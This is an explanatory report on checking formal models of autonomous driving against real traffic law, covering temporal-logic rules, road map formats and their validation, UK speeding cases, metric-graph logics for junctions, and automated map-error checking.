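# Checking formal models of autonomous driving against real traffic rules

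## What has to match: the law, the road, the map and the formal rules

A formal model of driving is a mathematical description of roads, vehicles and traffic rules that is precise enough for software to analyze. Such models come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that began with checking digital circuits and computer programs. Control engineers and roboticists later adopted its tools for moving machines. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work for self-driving cars. Most of the rules are familiar to any driver, such as stopping at a red light, keeping clear of pedestrians and leaving a gap behind the car in front.

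The model consists of a map model and a set of formal rules. The map model describes roads, lanes, junctions, signs and signals. The formal rules are driving rules written as logical formulas that are each true or false for a given drive. Neither part is much use without the other. For example, a computer cannot apply a rule about giving way at a junction unless the map marks where the junction begins and which lanes lead into it.

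### What a map file contains

OpenDRIVE is a file format that car makers and simulator companies use to exchange road networks. Its publisher, the standards body ASAM (2026), released version 1.9.0 in May 2026. Every road in an OpenDRIVE file follows a reference line, to which its lanes and elevation profile attach. Inside a junction, short connecting roads link each incoming road to the outgoing roads. ASAM's *Terms and definitions* distinguishes signals, such as stop lines, which influence traffic directly, from objects, such as parking boxes, which do not.

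An OpenDRIVE file may describe a real network or an invented one. People draw some files by hand in an editor, convert others from existing maps and derive others from scans of real roads. A file that follows the format is therefore no evidence that the road exists.

Lanelet maps are built from lanelets, which are short pieces of drivable lane between a left and a right line. In Lanelet2, a map framework for automated driving, a program can look up traffic signs, traffic lights, speed limits and right of way through "regulatory elements". For right of way, it gets the lanes whose traffic has priority. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) points out that Lanelet2 does not cover overtaking, following distance or merging in turn. Those have to come from the formal rules.

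### Rules as formulas

Most formal rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. Mehdipour and colleagues write a speed limit like this:

G[0,T] (v(t) < v_max)

Read aloud: "at every moment from the start of the drive to time T, the car's speed is below the limit." A second formula of theirs concerns pedestrians:

G (por → (sd U pos))

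The rule "Always, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement" uses three predicates, the basic yes-or-no statements of a formal rule. They are por (pedestrian on road), sd (car slows down) and pos (pedestrian on pavement).

Even formulas this short settle details that the English leaves open. The speed rule uses "<" rather than "≤", so a car at exactly the limit breaks the formula, although the British offence is to exceed the limit. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If the pedestrian gets into a parked car and never reaches the pavement, the drive breaks the second rule even if the driver was considerate throughout.

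Predicates can also hide a good deal of arithmetic. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, contains the rule "always, if another vehicle precedes this one, keep a safe distance". Behind "safe distance" stands a calculation:

d_safe = v² / (2·|a_min|) − v_obs² / (2·|a_obs,min|) + v·t_d

The safe distance is the follower's braking distance minus the leader's, plus the distance the follower covers during a delay t_d before braking. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 18 metres with a delay of one second and about 11 metres with a delay of half a second, although the temporal logic formula is the same in both cases.

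### Traces, monitors and the uses of a model

A trace is a time-stamped record of where vehicles were and what they did, from a sensor or a simulator. A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports which formal rules it breaks. If a trace contains speeds of 28, 29 and 31 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit, a monitor for the speed rule reports a violation at the third reading. Some temporal logics also give a degree of satisfaction, called robustness. Here it would be −1 km/h, the worst margin in the trace.

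Monitors can check recorded drives offline or run online while the car is moving. Mehdipour and colleagues find that online monitoring is more common in autonomous driving, partly because a result after the drive may come too late for the car to recover.

Logicians write τ ⊨ φ to mean that a trace τ satisfies a rule φ, and the main uses of a formal model all depend on this relation. In a proof, software or a mathematician shows that every trace the model allows satisfies φ. In monitoring, software checks whether one actual trace does. In test generation, or falsification, software searches for a trace that breaks φ and is therefore worth testing. In planning, the car's software chooses the car's next movements so that the resulting trace satisfies φ.

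Formal proofs so far cover only a small part of traffic law. All the verification papers in Mehdipour and colleagues' survey prove that some undesired event, typically a collision, never happens, and most of the methods concern following another vehicle or keeping and changing lanes. A later survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), describes encoding a whole traffic code as arduous and notes that researchers often begin with a subset, such as motorway rules.

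### Verification and validation

Suppose engineers prove that their car never exceeds 50 km/h on a certain street, and a computer confirms that every step of the proof is correct. If the limit on that street is 30 km/h, the car may still break the law on every trip. Nobody will find the mistake by rereading the proof, because the mistake is in the choice of 50 km/h as the limit.

The engineers have done verification, which means checking that a map, a vehicle or a drive satisfies a written specification, but they have skipped validation, which means checking that the specification matches what the law requires and that the map describes the real road. Engineers in other fields make much the same distinction. In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows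 that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", two questions repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

NASA's definition concerns products, but a traffic rule is closer to a requirement. In a talk to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied the words "verification" and "validation" to requirements as well. In their table, validating a requirement means asking whether it properly represents what the customer needs. This is the sense of validation that matters for formal rules, with the law in place of the customer.

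### The four matches

**Legal text and formal rule.** A person reading a traffic rule fills in details that a formula has to state as explicit predicates. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) spells out these details for the rule that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The road has at least two lanes, the line separates opposing traffic, and "using the oncoming lane" means entering the lane for traffic in the other direction. The formula must also not forbid overtaking that stays out of the oncoming lane, such as when a car passes a cyclist without leaving its own lane.

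Exceptions make it harder to match formal rules to the law. In a 2018 consultation with its counterpart for England and Wales, the Scottish Law Commission observed that even apparently straightforward road rules carry many implicit exceptions, which depend on common sense, personal judgement and prosecutors' discretion. The two commissions thought that a "digital highway code" might be desirable but "extremely difficult to produce" (quoted in Out-Law News' *Driverless cars*). Words such as "sufficient" also make matching harder, because courts settle their limits case by case. Lawyers call this quality open texture.

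**Regulation order and posted sign.** A general traffic code does not set the speed limit for each street, but in Britain a traffic authority can do so with a traffic regulation order. The government guidance *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes this order as a legal document, usually on paper. Drivers see the posted sign rather than the order, and the two can differ.

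In *Wawrzynczyk v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Constabulary* (2000), signs for a temporary speed limit suggested a longer stretch than the order covered. The court held that the order remained valid and that a driver who was speeding within the stretch it covered was properly convicted. A map based on those signs would have shown the limit on road where no order imposed it.

A map drawn from orders alone has the opposite weakness, because it does not show whether signs are missing. Whether a missing sign matters can depend on the street lighting. *Traffic signs for indicating speed restrictions* (2001), the text of section 85 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 as it then stood, bars a speeding conviction on a road without the specified street lighting unless signs indicate the limit. *Humber v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2008), a case note from the LCCSA, an association of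 London solicitors, reports that the prosecution need not prove that the authority provided signs on a road that has a 30 mph limit because of its street lamps.

Mismatches between the map and the road or its signs have more familiar causes. A survey goes out of date, someone types the wrong number, or roadworks bring in a temporary limit that the highway authority fails to communicate. Digital data from the authorities will help, but it is one more description that can be wrong. A digital traffic regulation order is only an extract from the legal order. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* says that some existing orders fit its data model poorly, and it does not guarantee that the model is free of errors. The duty on English authorities to publish orders in this form still awaits legislation. Some maps have the more basic fault of being internally inconsistent,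 and Bozga and Sifakis (2021) found in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* that industrial simulators gave no support for checking this.

**The model's verdict and the legal verdict.** Finally, the monitor's verdict has to match the one a competent lawyer or a court would reach. The England and Wales High Court's decision in *Coombes v DPP* (2006) shows that the two can differ even when the map has the right limit. In July 2005 John Coombes drove at 46 mph on a country road with a 30 mph limit. The order setting the limit was in force, the roadside signs had the correct position, height and shape, and there were two "30" roundels on the road surface. A monitor with an accurate map and the speed formula above would report that he exceeded the limit by 16 mph.

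The magistrates convicted Coombes, and the Crown Court dismissed his appeal by two votes to one, but the High Court allowed his further appeal. Overgrown hedges had hidden the roadside signs until a driver drew level with them, so a motorist arriving lawfully at 40 mph from the previous stretch would have had no time to slow to 30. The court held that one must be able to reasonably expect the signs to convey the limit in time for a driver to slow down, and that it made no difference whether Coombes already knew the limit.

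One could repair the formula by adding a condition that the signs are visible early enough. The map would then have to include the hedge and how far it had grown by July, but ASAM leaves roadside trees to other file formats. Perhaps not every developer should want the repair, either. The High Court decided whether a driver could be convicted, and a company that wants its cars to keep to 30 wherever an order sets that limit may prefer the simpler rule.

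The people who write a formal rule have to decide which legal question it should encode. Another possible question is whether police would ordinarily penalise the driver. Under guidelines cited by the Scottish Law Commission, a fixed penalty is appropriate only from 10 per cent plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A car travelling at 33 mph there breaks the limit and the formula, but its driver would ordinarily receive no fixed penalty.

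### Why a proof cannot supply the matches

A proof derives statements from others that are taken as given. In a formal model of driving, the givens include the map and the formulas. For a map m and a formula φ, a finished proof establishes a statement of the form "for every trace τ that is possible on m, τ ⊨ φ". That statement does not refer to the street, the statute or the court. Each of the four matches has at least one side that is not a mathematical object, so no derivation inside the model can establish that the two sides match.

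Engineers can add a finer map or a set of photographs, and software can compare these with the original map and find real disagreements. But this only compares descriptions with one another, and the new ones also have to match the road. At some point somebody has to look at the road or read the law.

The safe-distance rule is a good test of this because researchers have proved so much about it. The German traffic code tells drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" so that they can stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly stops. Esterle and colleagues report that Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to prove their version of the safe-distance predicate correct. The proof ties the predicate to a mathematical account of how two cars brake. It doesn't establish whether a German judge would accept the resulting distance as sufficient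 on a wet road, given those assumptions about braking and reaction time, because that is a legal question.

### The order of the checks

Some checks make sense only after others. For example, when a recorded drive breaks a rule, the driver, the rule or the map may be at fault, and the result is hard to interpret until the map has been checked. The sequence below therefore starts with the model and its map and leaves traffic until late.

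| Check | Error it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| Build a model that ties the rules to a map | Rules that refer to things the map does not contain |
| Check the map against itself, the road and the legal orders | Lanes that do not connect, signs that are missing or out of date, limits that no order supports |
| Turn the legal text into precise rules | Lost exceptions, and numbers with no basis in law |
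| Check rules that a language model has translated | Formulas that run but differ in meaning from the text |
| Test the written rules | Contradictions, gaps, and vacuous rules, which constrain nothing |
| Compare the rules with recorded human driving | Rules and predicates that condemn ordinary lawful driving |
| Run simulations | Wrong verdicts in situations too rare or dangerous to wait for |
| Learn from vehicles on public roads | Violations and situations that nobody put into the model |

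## Build a model that ties driving rules to a map

The rule "yield to the vehicle on the right" depends on which road is to the right of which, and program code outside the logic often determines this. Bozga and Sifakis instead included the map in the logic, so one formula can describe a junction, the vehicles at it and what they must do next. They object that formulas in plain temporal logic leave the road layout implicit, and that the implied layout is usually a simple multi-lane road.

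### Maps as metric graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. In a metric graph, each edge also has a segment with a length. On a map, the vertices are positions on the road, and each edge is a stretch of road that traffic follows in one direction. A car's position is either a vertex or a pair (e, a), meaning "a metres along edge e".

The distance from one position to another is the length of the shortest drive between them, or infinity if there is no such drive. It can differ from the distance back. On a one-way loop of 400 metres, if a point is 100 metres ahead of a car, the drive from that point back to the car's position is 300 metres.

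Bozga and Sifakis read segments at three levels of detail. An interval records only a length, so a straight road and a winding one of 120 metres are both [0, 120]. A curve records the path's shape in the plane. Curves can be put together from two basic pieces:

- line[a, φ] is a straight line of length a with heading φ.
- arc[r, φ, θ] is an arc of radius r that starts with heading φ and turns through the angle θ.

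A region is a curve with a width, so it covers a strip of road surface. Intervals are enough for rules about the distance to the car in front. Rules about turning, or about which vehicle is on the other's right, need curves. Checking whether a wide lorry fits through a gap requires regions.

Any two intervals join into a longer one, but two curves join only if the second starts in the direction the first ends. Regions must also have equal widths to join.

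There are two ways to change the amount of detail in a map. Refinement adds vertices, for example by splitting a 120-metre edge into pieces of 50 and 70 metres at a new side entrance. Bozga and Sifakis prove that this changes neither the possible drives nor the distances. Abstraction replaces regions with curves, or curves with intervals, and it can add new drives. Suppose a 50-metre road meets a 30-metre road at a sharp corner. As curves they do not join, because their directions differ, but as intervals they form an 80-metre drive.

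Every drive on the detailed map therefore has a counterpart on the coarse one, but some drives on the coarse map have no counterpart on the detailed one. If software finds a violation on the coarse map, somebody still has to check that a car could drive that route. Distances on the coarse map can also be too short, because it may contain a shortcut that doesn't exist on the detailed map.

### A logic for maps, a logic for scenes and a logic for time

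The first of the three logics, Metric Configuration Logic (MCL), describes maps. Its basic formula, x –s→ x′, means "the map consists of one edge, with segment s, from x to x′". A plus sign combines formulas for smaller maps into a formula for a larger one. A map satisfies φ₁ + φ₂ if its edges can be divided into two groups, possibly overlapping, where the first satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂. For example, the formula for a ring road of four stretches is the sum of four edge formulas. Joining them with an ordinary "and" would not work, because the whole map would have to be each of the single edges at once.

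A town contains more than one junction, so the logic also needs a way to state that a map has a certain junction somewhere. Bozga and Sifakis write this as ~φ, short for φ + true, which means that some part of the map satisfies φ and the rest can be anything.

The second logic, Mobile MCL (M2CL), adds vehicles, traffic lights and signs. Each vehicle has a position, an itinerary, a speed, a lane and a waiting time, measured from when it stopped. The predicate [c@j] means that vehicle c is in junction j, and [c meets(d) o] means that c will reach object o after travelling a distance d along its itinerary. One M2CL formula can describe a whole scene. In an example that Bozga and Sifakis borrow from the OpenSCENARIO file format, a test car on a two-lane road is 84 metres behind one vehicle and 100 metres ahead of a faster one. In the next scene, the faster vehicle has overtaken the test car and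 is 20 metres ahead of it.

Temporal M2CL (TM2CL) is the third logic. It adds "next" and "until", from which "always" and "eventually" follow, and a driving rule for a junction then has this form:

~ζ(j) → Φ(j)

The formula means that if the map contains a junction j of shape ζ, then the temporal rule Φ holds there. Because this ties the rule to the map, an error in the map can stop the rule from applying. If the mapmaker has left out one arm of a crossroads, the condition for a four-way junction is false, so the rule requires nothing and a monitor will report no violation however badly people drive there.

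### An all-way stop as a graph

At an all-way stop, every approach to the junction has a stop sign and drivers take turns. Bozga and Sifakis represent a four-way junction as a metric graph with four entrances, u₁ to u₄, and four exits, v₁ to v₄. Let u₁ be the entrance for traffic from the west and u₂ the entrance for traffic from the south, and let v₃ be the exit to the east and v₄ the exit to the north. A heading of 0 is east and π/2 is north. The table shows four of the edges, using a radius r of 6 metres for right turns and an offset d of 4 metres between the lanes into and out of the junction.

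| Edge | Segment | Movement | Metres east, metres north |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ to v₃ | line[2r + d, 0] | Straight on, from west to east | (16, 0) |
| u₁ to v₄ | arc[r + d, 0, π/2] | Left turn, from west to north | (10, 10) |
| u₂ to v₄ | line[2r + d, π/2] | Straight on, from south to north | (0, 16) |
| u₂ to v₃ | arc[r, π/2, −π/2] | Right turn, from south to east | (6, 6) |

The four edges have to fit together in the plane. Put u₁ at (0, 0). The first edge then puts v₃ at (16, 0), and the second puts v₄ at (10, 10). Following the third edge back from v₄ puts u₂ at (10, −6). The right turn from u₂ ends at (16, 0), the position of v₃, so the edges fit. If the right-turn radius were 5 metres instead of 6, the turn would end at (15, −1) and miss v₃, so the junction could not be drawn.

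The same calculation shows a slip in the paper's general formula for an arc. As printed, the formula gives (−6, −6) for this right turn unless one enters the radius as a negative number, although the worked example uses the intended value. If a programmer copied the formula, cars would reverse when turning right, and the check would fail.

We can now define "on the right" exactly. Entrance x is right of entrance x′ if the straight edge from x′ and a right-turn edge from x lead to the same exit. For example, the straight edge from u₁ and the right turn from u₂ both lead to v₃, so u₂ is right of u₁. This matches the ordinary meaning, since a driver heading east has south on the right.

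### Two rules, symbol by symbol

The first rule is that a driver who arrives when no other vehicle is present can proceed. In the notation of the earlier speed-limit formula, Bozga and Sifakis's version is:

∀c ∀st G( [st@j.en] ∧ [c@j.en] ∧ ¬∃c′( c′ ≠ c ∧ [c′@j] ) → F [c@j] )

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ∀c ∀st G | For every vehicle c and every stop sign st, at every moment: |
| [st@j.en] ∧ [c@j.en] | if the sign is at entrance en of junction j, and c is at that entrance, |
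| ∧ ¬∃c′( c′ ≠ c ∧ [c′@j] ) | and there is no vehicle c′, other than c, in the junction, |
| → F [c@j] | then c is eventually in the junction. |

The English version of the rule allows the driver to go, but the formula requires it. This is one of several discrepancies people find when they test the written rules.

The second rule concerns two vehicles that arrive at the same time, when the one on the right has priority:

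∀c ∀c′ G( [c@j.en] ∧ [c′@j.en′] ∧ c.wt = c′.wt ∧ [j.en right-of j.en′ in j] → [c′@j.en′] U [c@j] )

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ∀c ∀c′ G | For every two vehicles c and c′, at every moment: |
| [c@j.en] ∧ [c′@j.en′] | if c is at entrance en and c′ is at entrance en′, |
| ∧ c.wt = c′.wt | and they have been waiting for the same time, |
| ∧ [j.en right-of j.en′ in j] | and c's entrance is to the right of the entrance where c′ is, |
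| → [c′@j.en′] U [c@j] | then c′ stays at its entrance until c is in the junction. |

Suppose a car from the west (c′, at u₁) and a car from the south (c, at u₂) have both been waiting for two seconds. Since u₂ is right of u₁, the western car must wait until the southern car has entered. If the western car goes first, the trace breaks the rule.

### The source of the rules

Bozga and Sifakis took the all-way-stop rules from Wikipedia's article on the subject, not from a statute or official handbook. For two roundabout rules, they used a page from Washington State's transport department, which is official guidance but not legislation.

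The formulas still serve their purpose, which was to show what the logic can express. But a car that satisfies all of them has only complied with an encyclopedia's summary of traffic rules, and the details of those rules differ between jurisdictions. Anyone who wants to use the formulas to judge legal compliance would first have to pick a jurisdiction and compare them with its law.

The formula applies the right-hand rule only when the two waiting times are equal, whereas the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* gives priority to the vehicle from the right when two vehicles arrive "at or about the same time". According to Denning, in *Who Has the Right of Way?*, the North Carolina statute applies when vehicles arrive at approximately the same time, and the court in *Dawson v. Jennette* (1971) held that a fraction of a second does not determine the right of way. Denning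 applies the same rule to four-way stops. If the western car stopped a tenth of a second before the southern one, the formula would not apply the right-hand rule, although a North Carolina court might well do so.

Teaching material from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, includes a rule that the formulas lack, "When in Doubt, Bail Out". Under this rule, a driver who has the right of way but feels uneasy should give it up. The material ranks it above all the familiar rules (first to stop, then the vehicle on the right, then traffic going straight). Adding it to the model would require a predicate for doubt, and it is not obvious what a car's software should measure to decide whether that predicate is true.

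### What software can check, and what it cannot decide

Bozga and Sifakis sort the validation problems in their framework into classes. They use "validation" broadly, and most of these problems count as verification in this report because each involves comparing one formal object with another.

| Question | Formal objects that software compares | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does this map satisfy the specification? | A metric graph and an MCL formula | Whether the graph matches the street |
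| Does this scene satisfy the specification? | A graph with vehicle positions, and an M2CL formula | Whether the vehicles were really there |
| Does this run satisfy the rule? | A graph, a sequence of states and a TM2CL formula | Whether the rule matches the law |
| Can any map or scene satisfy the specification? | A formula and all the models that the logic allows | Whether such a road exists, or should |

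For the third question, they propose using one program to turn the temporal part of the rule into a small monitor that steps through the run, and a constraint solver to work out at each step which statements about the map and the vehicles are true. The 2021 paper only sketches this method, which is based on their earlier work with a similar logic.

Answering the last question helps find contradictions, since a specification that no map can satisfy contains a mistake. It also shows whether one specification follows from another, because φ₁ implies φ₂ exactly when nothing can satisfy φ₁ while breaking φ₂.

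The question is undecidable in general, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every MCL formula. MCL has edges, equality between vertices, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, so it can express any first-order statement about directed graphs, and no program can decide for every such statement whether some graph satisfies it. A program could try maps with one vertex, then two, then three. This search may find a suitable map if one exists, but if none exists, there is no general rule for when to stop.

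The problem becomes manageable once the author fixes the layout. Bozga and Sifakis call a specification complete if it names every vertex, states that there are no others, and gives the exact number of edges between each pair. The segments on those edges can remain unknown. For example, an author could fix three junctions and the roads between them, then ask whether any choice of lengths makes every route from the first junction to the third at least 500 metres long while keeping the total road length under two kilometres. Software can replace each "there is a vertex" with a finite list of cases, which leaves a formula about segments alone. If the segments are intervals, this formula becomes arithmetic on real numbers, which a program can decide. Scenes reduce to maps in a similar way if the formula only asserts that a fixed number of vehicles exist.

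This result does not cover the all-way-stop rules, because the proof covers only intervals, and "right of", "opposite" and "turn left" have no meaning without curves. The classification also does not cover checking whether a set of temporal rules can be satisfied together, or proving that every possible run of a driving system obeys a rule. Bozga and Sifakis think whole systems are too complex for such a proof and propose testing them in a simulator with a monitor attached.

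### Other ways to write the model

Combining lanelets with temporal logic keeps the map and the rules separate. Lanelet2's lists of priority lanes work for junctions of any shape, as long as the lists are correct, and the formula deals with the order of events. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on the UK Highway Code, in which Rule 171, on stop signs, becomes roughly "stop until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters". "There is a safe gap" is a single predicate, so whoever programs it must decide where the gap is and how long it has to be, and a reader cannot tell from the formula whether those decisions are right.

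**Multi-lane spatial logic.** Schwammberger and Alves wanted the gap to appear in the formula. Their logic divides the road into lane segments and crossing segments, and its most distinctive operator, "chop" (⌢), places one stretch of road in front of another. They describe a safe gap at a junction like this:

(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)

Car E occupies road outside the crossing (cs). The road directly in front of it is free and also outside the crossing, and a safe gap sg(E) on the crossing comes after that. A safe gap is free space at least as long as the car's "size", which a sensor function provides.

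The logic describes one moment at a time, so Schwammberger and Alves model behaviour over time with timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. The spatial formulas serve as conditions for moving from one state to the next. They formalised three of the Highway Code's 14 junction rules and expect the others to be fairly easy. However, they model pedestrians crudely. A pedestrian is a fixed point that is either present or absent, as if a crosswalk appeared across the whole road whenever somebody wanted to cross. The logic can express that a pedestrian is in the way, but not that someone on the pavement is about to step out, because the model has no pavement.

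**Answer set programming** is a kind of logic programming in which the programmer writes facts and rules and a solver works out what follows. In *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala used it to encode the California driver handbook's rules for intersections without stop or yield signs. These rules take about 150 lines of code, and each sentence of them in the handbook has a recognisable counterpart in the program. For example, the rule for yielding to the right is almost a transcription: V1 must yield to V2 if both are at the intersection, they arrived at the same time and V2 is on the right of V1.

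The predicates contain words that are difficult to define. The handbook does not define "on the right", so Karimi and Duggirala count a road as on the right if its direction is more than 30 and less than 150 degrees counterclockwise from the driver's own. One of their examples is an intersection in Worcester, Massachusetts, where neighbouring roads meet at 92, 55, 122 and 91 degrees. Each of the four roads has another on its right by their definition, but none does by Bozga and Sifakis's, which requires a right turn of exactly 90 degrees. To apply the rule there with Bozga and Sifakis's definition, a mapmaker would have to redraw the roads so that they met at right angles.

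Karimi and Duggirala also define "at the same time" more leniently. They count time in steps and treat two arrivals within one step as simultaneous. This is closer to the "approximately" in North Carolina's law, but two arrivals that are very close together can fall in different steps. With half-second steps, arrivals at 0.01 and 0.49 seconds are simultaneous, but arrivals at 0.49 and 0.51 seconds are not.

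Their program works out what each vehicle must do now from what has happened so far, which suits a controller or a monitor. A vehicle commits a violation if it enters the intersection when the program's last output for it was "stop". The program does not prove anything about all possible futures. It also assumes that vehicles go where their turn signals indicate and never reverse in the intersection. A game engine calculates the geometry, such as whether two paths through the intersection overlap. Schwammberger and Alves therefore classify this work as not formalising the spatial side of traffic rules, which is fair if one considers only the logic.

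Karimi and Duggirala validated their model by watching simulated traffic and judging whether it looked right. They write that a more rigorous method would count the scenarios in which the program requires a stop where the handbook was not meant to require one, or fails to require a stop where it was. They refer to legislators, attorneys, police and transportation engineers for the true meaning of the rules.

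A **process algebra** describes a system as components that run side by side and exchange messages. *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) presents two models of a self-driving car, one for control and one for perception, written in LNT, a language of this type. In the control model, the map is a graph of streets and crossroads, and a vehicle fills a whole street at a time. In the perception model, the map is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, and the car's sensor covers a five-by-five area.

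Software can explore every behaviour of such a model. The first model has 59,781 states for a map of 22 streets and 8 crossroads, with two moving obstacles that each make one random move. A laptop generates these states in about a minute. The software can also derive test scenarios, such as one that leads to a collision with a pedestrian.

But the properties that Marsso and colleagues describe are not traffic rules. One is that the car's recorded position is consistent with its last move. Another is that every run ends with an arrival, a collision or the obstacles running out of moves, so a run that ends in a crash satisfies it. To check a right-of-way rule, one would first have to add the relevant facts to the map. The two maps are also separate, though Marsso and colleagues hope to unify them. Metric graphs have an advantage here because their theory includes the relation between a coarse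 map and a detailed one.

No language in this group is best for everything. Metric graphs represent road layout most explicitly, but the published decision procedure covers only their simplest form. If a lawyer needs to be able to read the rules, the California program is probably the best model to follow, provided that the lawyer also sees the definitions of the predicates.

### From stating rules to designing a driver

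More recently, the metric-graph work has moved from stating rules towards building a car that obeys them. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) uses the same kind of map to design an autopilot. The paper was first titled "Safe by Design" and was last revised in February 2026.

The idea is that driving consists of a few types of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. The autopilot has a policy for each, and in merging and crossing it first approaches with caution and proceeds only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign the condition is:

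V_a · t + B(V_a) ≤ d_a

Here d_a is the distance of the approaching vehicle from the crossing point, V_a is the speed limit on its road, t is the time the autopilot's car needs to get clear, and B(V_a) is the braking distance from that speed. If the limit is 50 km/h, the autopilot's car needs four seconds, and vehicles brake at 3.4 m/s², the approaching vehicle covers about 56 metres in that time and needs another 28 to stop. The autopilot's car may go only if the other vehicle is at least 84 metres from the crossing point.

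Bozga and Sifakis prove that if all vehicles start in a safe state and follow these policies, they never collide and always obey the applicable traffic regulations. The proof assumes that junctions and merging points are far enough apart that a driver sees only one at a time, and that speed limits do not rise on the approach to a junction. It also assumes that a car's field of view never shrinks as the car moves forward, and that a car at the entrance of a junction can see all of it. The model contains vehicles and signals but no pedestrians.

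The theorem's guarantee at an all-way stop depends on which rules count as "applicable traffic regulations". The new policy drops the rule about yielding to the right and lets a car go when the junction is clear and it stopped before the other waiting cars. Bozga and Sifakis exclude equal stopping times and suggest that an additional protocol could settle them, for example by ranking the entrances in a fixed order. At a four-way junction, any fixed order would break the right-hand rule for at least one pair of drivers, because that rule is circular: south has priority over west, east over south, north over east and west over north. The theorem would still hold for collisions, but "complying with traffic regulations" would mean complying with a rule that the designers chose.

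Bozga and Sifakis have yet to implement the autopilot and test it in simulation, and they plan to add U-turns, parking and more detailed two-dimensional maps. They also assume that a separate perception module supplies the map, including road geometry, signs and obstacles, so an error in any of these directly affects the autopilot's decisions.

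## Check the map against itself, the road and the legal orders

Bozga and Sifakis's collision theorem assumes the map is correct, and so does any monitor that looks up a speed limit. The easiest way to test a map is to look for contradictions inside the file, which a program can find without knowing the street. The next step is to compare the file with the street using vehicle sensors, and the last is to compare it with the regulation orders. The search for contradictions comes first because they spoil the later comparisons. For example, if the file attaches a sign to a lane that does not exist, nobody knows which stretch of road to look at.

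### Contradictions inside the file

*Map Verification and Repairing Using Formalized Map Specifications* (Maierhofer, Ballnath and Althoff, 2023) describes a program that tests a lanelet map against more than 50 conditions and repairs the map where it fails them. The conditions are logical formulas about lanelets, signs, traffic lights and intersections. The undecidability of Metric Configuration Logic does not prevent this check, because the program checks one finite map and can try every combination of its elements.

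One condition concerns lanelets that follow each other:

id(l₂) ∈ suc(l₁) → end(l₁) = start(l₂)

If lanelet l₁ lists lanelet l₂ as a successor, the last points of l₁'s two boundary lines must be the first points of l₂'s. Otherwise the road has a gap, and a planner could accept a path that leaves the road there. Conversely, if the points coincide, l₁ must list l₂ as a successor. Maierhofer and colleagues keep these as two conditions instead of one "if and only if" because a violation of the first is repaired by correcting the points, and a violation of the second by correcting the list of successors.

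A third condition concerns traffic signs. For every sign s there must be a lanelet l that refers to it, and l must have a boundary point p close by:

‖pos(s) − p‖ < d

Maierhofer and colleagues set the distance d to 10 metres. In their format a boundary is a list of points, so the formula, taken literally, measures the distance to the nearest listed point rather than to the nearest part of the line. If a straight lanelet is 60 metres long and has boundary points only at its ends, a correctly placed sign beside the middle is about 30 metres from each point and fails the check.

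Other conditions are simpler. No two elements may share an ID, the left and right boundaries of a lanelet must not cross, and a lanelet must not be both urban and rural. The last condition matters for traffic rules wherever the default speed limit depends on the road type.

The program sorts the conditions into groups and works through them in order of priority. For each group, it finds all the violations and applies a repair function to each one. The order matters because the published algorithm visits each group only once. Repairing a boundary line can change whether two neighbouring lanes share a boundary, so the program must check boundary lines before it checks neighbouring lanes. It returns the repaired map and a list of every error it found.

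Maierhofer and colleagues ran the program on 671 public maps in the CommonRoad format, which researchers use to test motion planners.

| Source of the maps | Maps | Maps that passed | Lanelets | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO, a traffic simulator | 203 | 28 | 8,144 | 1,902 |
| NGSIM | 35 | 0 | 823 | 544 |
| Scenario Factory, a scenario generator | 320 | 5 | 19,872 | 2,426 |
| "Interactive" maps | 81 | 0 | 2,089 | 3,991 |
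| Hand-crafted | 32 | 14 | 504 | 262 |
| All | 671 | 47 | 31,432 | 9,125 |

Only 7 per cent of the maps passed. The most common errors were neighbouring lanes without a common boundary, signs too far from their lanes, and gaps between successive lanelets. The hand-crafted maps passed most often, but they are small and contain about four times as many errors per lanelet as the Scenario Factory maps.

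I would not read the 7 per cent as a failure rate for the maps in commercial vehicles.

These are research maps, and the conditions are strict. As printed, the successor condition requires the points to be exactly equal, so a one-millimetre gap counts as an error, just as a missing road does.

Testing all the maps against 54 conditions took 1,760 seconds, or about one second per kilometre of lane, and the repairs took another 30. Maierhofer and colleagues also wrote 12 of the conditions in three other logics and timed standard tools on them:

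| Method | Seconds for all 671 maps |
|---|---|
| Their own evaluator | 108 |
| Satisfiability modulo theories | 1,152 |
| Answer set programming | 2,441 |
| Description logic | 50,174 |

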